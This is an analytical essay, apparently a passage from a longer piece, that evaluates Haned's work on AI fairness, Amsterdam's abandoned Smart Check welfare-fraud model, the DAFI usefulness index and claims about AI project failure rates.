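Leaving sensitive attributes such as ethnicity out of a model doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs may carry the same information. A postcode can be closely related to ethnicity, and a data scientist who doesn't know anyone's ethnicity may not notice this. Bilgin and Haned concluded that correcting a real model is sometimes impossible.

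Practitioners also need ground truth, meaning the correct answers, to judge whether a model's outcomes are fair, but they often don't have it. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Missing ground truth matters more for measures that count a model's errors than for statistical parity, which compares only the decisions. Both kinds of measure require knowing who belongs to which group.

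As remedies, Bilgin and Haned proposed that companies and universities exchange realistic data while preserving confidentiality, and that organisations offer "bias bounties", paying developers to find bias as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. They also recommended that developers and stakeholders work together throughout a project, since technical staff may not be able to judge its effects on their own.

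These proposals are sensible, but the first two don't fully solve the problem the article describes. Better public data would help researchers build better tools, but a company would still not know the ethnicity of its customers, and neither would a bounty hunter.

### Interviews, a new law and an abandoned model

More recent evidence suggests that missing data are only part of the difficulty. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries. The practitioners reported unbalanced data and gaps in coverage, but also unclear definitions of fairness, little support for measuring it and tight schedules. Their teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

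Better data would not change those priorities. A study of 26 people can't show how common each problem is, but Boufaied and colleagues also cite earlier research that is closer to Bilgin and Haned's argument, including a survey of 267 practitioners. The survey found that practitioners had to audit their systems with limited demographic information, which made the metrics from academic research hard to apply.

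European law has since removed part of the legal obstacle. The AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk AI systems to process especially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if organisations cannot detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

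The newly covered organisations have no duty under this provision to look for bias, and the permission is of little immediate use to a company that has never collected the data. Two of the safeguards also work against what Bilgin and Haned wanted. An organisation may not transfer the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it, which seems to exclude university researchers and outside bounty hunters. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, if not earlier, which makes it harder to check whether the bias has come back.

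Bias did return in Amsterdam, but in the opposite direction. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describe what happened. The city says it consulted the Civic AI Lab, among other outside groups. The reporting quotes the lab's scientific director, Sennay Ghebreab, warning that historical data would bring historical bias with them. It does not mention Haned, and there is no sign that she worked on the model.

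Smart Check is a useful test because the city had much of what practitioners usually lack. It kept gender, nationality and age out of the model's 15 inputs but could still use them to check for bias. Its staff also reinvestigated applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the city could estimate how often the model was wrong. However, the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

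Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity compares these) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

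The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. If applications worth investigating really are more common in one group, no model that wrongly flags people can equalise all four measures. Even a perfect model would flag the two groups at different rates. The city's choice of measure illustrates Haned's "someone decides". It chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

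The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, in the same direction as in the parity example. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

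The system probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance in a pilot of this size. The case supports Bilgin and Haned's call to study a system's long-term effects. It gives less reason to expect realistic data to help, because the city had such data and still couldn't make the correction last.

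### Whether to build the system at all

In *Humane Conversations*, a University of Amsterdam webinar on 26 February 2021, Haned and Ghebreab argued that more algorithms for removing bias are "not the only solution". For them, the fundamental question was whether researchers and practitioners should design and deploy potentially biased systems at all.

Haned closed her April 2021 talk in a similar way, with a list of questions that began "Why do you need an automated system for this task?" The others included what a fair outcome would be, when the system fails and who is responsible for its errors. (She later argued that work on responsible AI also neglects whether a system is useful.)

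Critics of Smart Check made much the same argument. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, called on the city to end the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, told the journalists that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

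The best reply came from Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, who pointed out that dropping the model was also a decision because it sent the city back to a process with its own biases. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

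Berkers and Chen are right that potential bias isn't a sufficient reason to reject a model, since every way of choosing whom to investigate is potentially biased, and a biased model may still be an improvement. Their reply doesn't justify Smart Check, though, because the pilot led to more investigations without much improvement in how they were chosen.

The city also had options besides the model and the caseworkers. It could have investigated fewer people or, as de Zwart suggested, built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Haned's question about why a task needs automation is valuable because it prompts people to discuss such alternatives early, whereas a bias test on a finished model comes too late for that.

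### The Civic AI Lab

Haned and Ghebreab were also running a laboratory that develops AI when they asked whether such systems should exist. In her 2019 lecture, Haned had already announced work with Ghebreab on "socially aware data science", which was to include people at the margins of society. In July 2020 the University of Amsterdam presented the Civic AI Lab, a collaboration with the City of Amsterdam and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The city promised €400,000 over four years, Vrije Universiteit €900,000 and the University of Amsterdam €1.5 million, a total of €2.8 million. The Dutch interior ministry is also a partner. The lab officially launched online on 10 December 2020.

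Haned directed the lab with Ghebreab and Jacco van Ossenbruggen, a computer scientist at Vrije Universiteit and CWI. In *AI for Social Good & Equality of Opportunity* (2020), they described its mission as developing AI that promotes rights such as health, education and employment while respecting equality and non-discrimination. They thought AI often increases inequality because organisations use it to save time and money. Their example was the British algorithm that predicted exam results during the pandemic, which relied partly on location data and produced biased predictions for students from poorer backgrounds.

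The lab started with five doctoral projects, in education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health. The city helped choose them and supplied data. In the education project, researchers worked with the city's education department on fairer models for dividing money between schools. Ghebreab told Silicon Canals that researchers in the mobility project studied why some groups in Amsterdam travel less than others. Another plan was to combine data on births and youth healthcare to find factors that predict later outcomes.

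The directors' question applies to that last plan. Predictions about children could help a city offer support early, but officials could also use them to single out families as risks. Whether the model is worth building depends on which use the city intends and how well it can prevent the other.

One of the lab's early projects examined how Amsterdam assigns pupils to secondary schools. The city uses an algorithm that relies on random lottery numbers, and some pupils end up at a school as low as eighteenth on their list. In a 2024 paper that Haned did not co-author, Tasnim, Weesie, Ghebreab and Baak simulated an alternative that minimises the average rank of the schools pupils receive. The alternative did better than the existing method, or about as well, in 14 of 16 scenarios, even when families misstated their preferences to gain an advantage.

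It is also uncertain how long she remained a director. Bruegel's profile for the September 2023 event is the latest dated evidence that she held the post. A more recent article from LAB42, a University of Amsterdam hub, describes Ghebreab as the lab's leader, but he was already its scientific director in 2020, so this doesn't establish whether or when Haned left.

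## Judging whether an AI project is worth building

Haned asks whether a task needs automation and then, more practically, whether the automated system would be useful. She thinks people concerned with responsible AI neglect the second question. In *Your AI is not as useful as you think*, Haned (2023) described responsible AI as a risk-based approach that focuses on high-risk applications and on avoiding or reducing harm and bias. Beneath this description she wrote "Functionality as an afterthought".

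She called the underlying attitude "AI saviorism", the view that AI can solve society's problems, which ignores the technical, social, economic and domain-specific constraints that make such systems unusable in practice. A year later, Haned applied the criticism to business in *Introducing DAFI* (2024). She argued that many organisations start AI projects without a clear idea of their likely impact, and that systems that don't work are the most common and most costly result. She blamed competition, hype, poor data and a lack of long-term strategy.

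### Unusable models and broken products

Both talks used the same example, a review of AI models meant to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) searched papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212 studies. Initial screening left 415, and a check for adequately documented methods left 62. Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

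Haned reported this correctly. It is good evidence that a rush of research can produce nothing usable, but it doesn't show how often organisations waste money on AI, because it covers only models from research papers in the first months of a pandemic. It also makes her contrast between bias and functionality seem less sharp, because one reason the models were unusable was bias in small datasets. Checking for that kind of bias would also have tested whether the models worked.

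Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued more broadly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that even critics of AI tend to assume it works. Fairness researchers often try to balance fairness against accuracy, which presumes that the uncorrected model was worth having. Auditors of hiring tools check whether a tool selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees.

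Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and sorted the failures into four kinds:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring from people's faces whether they are criminals.
- Engineering failures. Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors.
- Failures after deployment. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year.
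- Communication failures. A start-up sold AI that would replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

These cases show how AI fails but not how often, because the team selected them from more than 800 entries for harm caused by a failure of the technology. The team also acknowledged exceptions to the neglect it described. American guidelines for medical software emphasised performance, and the European Union's draft AI Act required performance checks before a product went on sale. Later in 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed products that don't work properly among the risks of general-purpose AI, with a taxonomy that matches the team's. "Afterthought" therefore reasonably describes where the emphasis lay, but it is too strong for the whole field.

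### Do 80% of AI projects fail?

Haned's 2024 slides also state, without a source, that "80% of AI projects fail". Bojinov (2023) had already written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* that "some estimates" put the failure rate as high as 80%, but there is no evidence that Haned took the figure from him.

Two forecasts from the research firm Gartner resemble the claim, though neither measured failure. In February 2018, Gartner (2018) predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that writers turned this into the popular claim that 85% of projects fail. In another release that October, Gartner (2018) predicted that 80% of projects through 2020 would "remain alchemy", meaning they would depend on a few specialists whose skills wouldn't spread through the organisation.

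Survey estimates of how often AI projects fail depend on what counts as failure. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) cited several surveys in which business leaders put the rate at 83% to 92%, though the article was about a man who sells software to fix the problem. Fortune (2025) reported an MIT finding that fewer than 20% of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage. But a pilot that goes no further may still have been useful, as Amsterdam's was when it exposed the faults of Smart Check. The podcast host Robert Wiblin criticised one failure statistic for counting a project as a success only if it brought a marked and sustained gain in profit or productivity within six months, which meant that a project that broke even counted as a failure.

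The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. In the newest survey, Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations about their uses of AI in late 2025. The managers reported that 28% of these projects fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. The failure rate is 20% if the rest count as partial successes and 72% if they count as failures. Haned's 80% is not a reliable failure rate for AI projects in general.

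Her explanation of why projects fail has better support. Of the managers who had seen setbacks, 38% blamed skill gaps and 38% blamed poor or scarce data. Those who had seen successes mainly credited integrating AI into existing work and having executives' backing. Stanford HAI describes a study in which three researchers spent four years with software developers at a multinational fashion company. One of the researchers, Arvind Karunakaran, traced the shortcomings of AI projects to the first interactions between developers and other employees.

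### Four indicators and one letter

Haned's remedy is the Data Analytics Functionality Index (DAFI), a label meant to help an organisation decide whether to pursue a project. She compares it to Nutri-Score, the European label that grades the nutritional value of food. Labels for datasets and for responsible AI already existed, but she wanted one for usefulness that would suit any kind of project and be quick to fill in.

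The 2023 version has 22 questions under four indicators:

| Indicator | What it covers | Number of questions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Whether the business question is clear | 5 | Does the project have a clear performance indicator? |
| Feasibility | Whether the organisation can carry out the project | 8 | Is the necessary data available and accessible? |
| Measurability | Whether people can act on the results | 3 | Can the organisation measure the tool's impact? |
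| Verifiability | Whether the organisation can check the system, and so trust it | 6 | Is there a ground truth to check the outcomes against? |

Each indicator gets a score, and an overall score determines the label. The best label means "high potential", the middle one means the project needs more scoping and preparation, and the worst means the organisation should consider postponing it. These labels presumably correspond to the grades A, B and C in Haned's case studies.

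The sources consulted do not give the weights of the answers or the cut-offs between grades. The weights could easily change which project scores higher. Suppose each "yes" earns one point. Project X passes three of the eight feasibility questions and every question under the other indicators. Project Y fails all three measurability questions, one of which also appears under utility, and passes everything else. If all 22 questions count equally, X gets 77% and Y 82%. If the four indicators count equally, X gets 84% and Y 70%.

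The repeated question is whether the tool affects one or more quantitative performance indicators, such as the accuracy of a sales forecast. If each indicator had equal weight, this question would determine 13% of the overall score, compared with 4% for the question of whether anyone in the organisation can check the model independently. The repetition may be an oversight in an early version, but it favours projects whose effects are easy to count.

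### Three organisations that tried it

In her 2024 talk, Haned described three uses of the index. In one, a clothing company wanted an AI product for customer service, had already wasted money on systems that didn't work, and had several vendors to choose from. Haned's procedure was to define the problem, map the people, skills and processes involved, calculate the scores, and then discuss the results. One vendor got an A and two got a C. She concluded that only one had offered something that could have been useful, but did not report whether the company bought it or how it performed.

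A retail chief executive, presumably from the same company, said the "real win" had been a closer look at how the company managed its data, and called the index "a process, not a magic number". If so, the benefit may have come from the discussion, and an ungraded list of questions might have worked as well.

Another organisation was considering a tool for succession planning, or identifying people who could later fill important posts. The tool got a B, with a high score for utility but low scores for measurability and verifiability. Haned also saw a high risk of unintended bias. She recommended that the organisation rethink the process in which it would use the tool and assess the tool's impact before deploying it. Her advice is sensible and more cautious than a B suggests.

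The third case was a government-affiliated agency investing in AI to prevent fraud. Its existing system scored low on verifiability, and Haned did not report an overall grade. The agency's staff discussed how to weigh fraud detection against budget and cost, and Haned concluded that the agency should improve the model and invest in monitoring. A year earlier, she had added automated fraud detection to the categories of Raji and colleagues as an example of an impossible task. If the task is impossible, improving the model as she recommended would not help.

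All three are Haned's accounts of her own tool. She reported no later outcomes and had no comparison group, so the accounts show that organisations can use DAFI to start a discussion, but not that it predicts which projects will succeed.

### What the questions miss

The succession-planning case shows the main weakness of a single letter grade, that high utility can make up for an inability to check the system. An organisation could avoid this by showing all four scores next to the grade, or by capping a project's grade at the level of its weakest indicator.

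DAFI has no question directly about unfair outcomes. The closest is whether the organisation has dealt with legal and compliance constraints. Another is whether end users will take part in development, but the users of a succession-planning tool are managers, not the employees who are passed over. Haned's other test projects included "personalised phishing campaigns", presumably simulated attacks for training staff. Fraudsters planning a real campaign could answer "yes" to almost every question except the legal one. DAFI rates how useful a project is to the organisation that runs it, so harm needs to be assessed separately.

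The questionnaire also omits two questions about usefulness. One is whether the task is possible, although impossible tasks are the first category in the taxonomy that Haned used. The other is why the task needs an automated system, which Haned herself asked in 2021. A company could therefore give an A to an elaborate model when a simple rule or an extra employee would do the job better.

A clear performance indicator may also be the wrong one. Arijit Sengupta, the software seller in Kahn's article, described a model that predicts which sales prospects will become customers and can become more accurate by picking only the near-certain buyers. If the company keeps retraining it on those buyers, the pool of prospects shrinks until there are too few customers to sustain the business. Such a project could pass DAFI's questions about performance indicators.

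Many of the answers are forecasts, whereas the sugar content of a breakfast cereal can be measured. Someone has to judge whether the tool is "likely to be developed in time to be useful", and that person may want the project to go ahead. Even honest answers can't guarantee success. Amsterdam could probably have answered "yes" to most of the questions about Smart Check, which had a clear purpose, data, staff and a validation phase, but the pilot still failed. In DAFI's favour, the city discovered the failure because it had prepared to check the results, as the verifiability questions encourage.

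Haned acknowledged that the index oversimplifies both the process and the data, and said organisations should use it alongside other performance indicators and practices. This is a fair answer to the complaint that 22 questions can't cover everything. It is less convincing as a defence of the single-letter label, because she promotes the label as a quick visual aid for people who struggle with complex information, and they are the least likely to check what it is based on.

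### Better models and the same organisations

Haned complained about "overhyped AI capabilities" in April 2023 and April 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. But he still found important areas where it was much worse than people.

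The research group Epoch AI measured such gaps on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

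A company that expects today's best models to replace a skilled employee outright may therefore still be disappointed, but dismissing AI's abilities in general would be badly out of date. These tests measure what a model can do, not whether a particular company has the necessary data, knows what it wants or will act on the results. Most of DAFI's questions concern the organisation, so they remain relevant however good the models become. Better models weaken the case for long advance assessments, because a company that can build a prototype cheaply may learn more by trying it, at least if mistakes would do little harm.

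### Safety as testing and monitoring

In the 2024 talk, Haned defined responsible AI as a set of practices, guidelines and tools that ensure AI systems are trustworthy, safe, and respectful of human rights and dignity. She divided it into fairness, accountability, transparency, and safety and reliability. Safety and reliability meant that people test and monitor AI systems, and accountability meant that they "operate as expected". In her 2019 lecture, accountability had been about evaluating harms and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

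Under the newer definition, a system that doesn't work isn't responsible AI. Two of her four principles therefore already include functionality, and her criticism applies better to how organisations practise responsible AI than to the idea itself.

The texts consulted contain no statement by Haned on risks from advanced AI. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of highly intelligent systems "extremely premature", partly because AI has to work at all before it can work too well. Haned's talks do not show whether she shares this view. It was a judgement about the AI of 2022, and much of its basis no longer holds given the abilities of the 2026 models.
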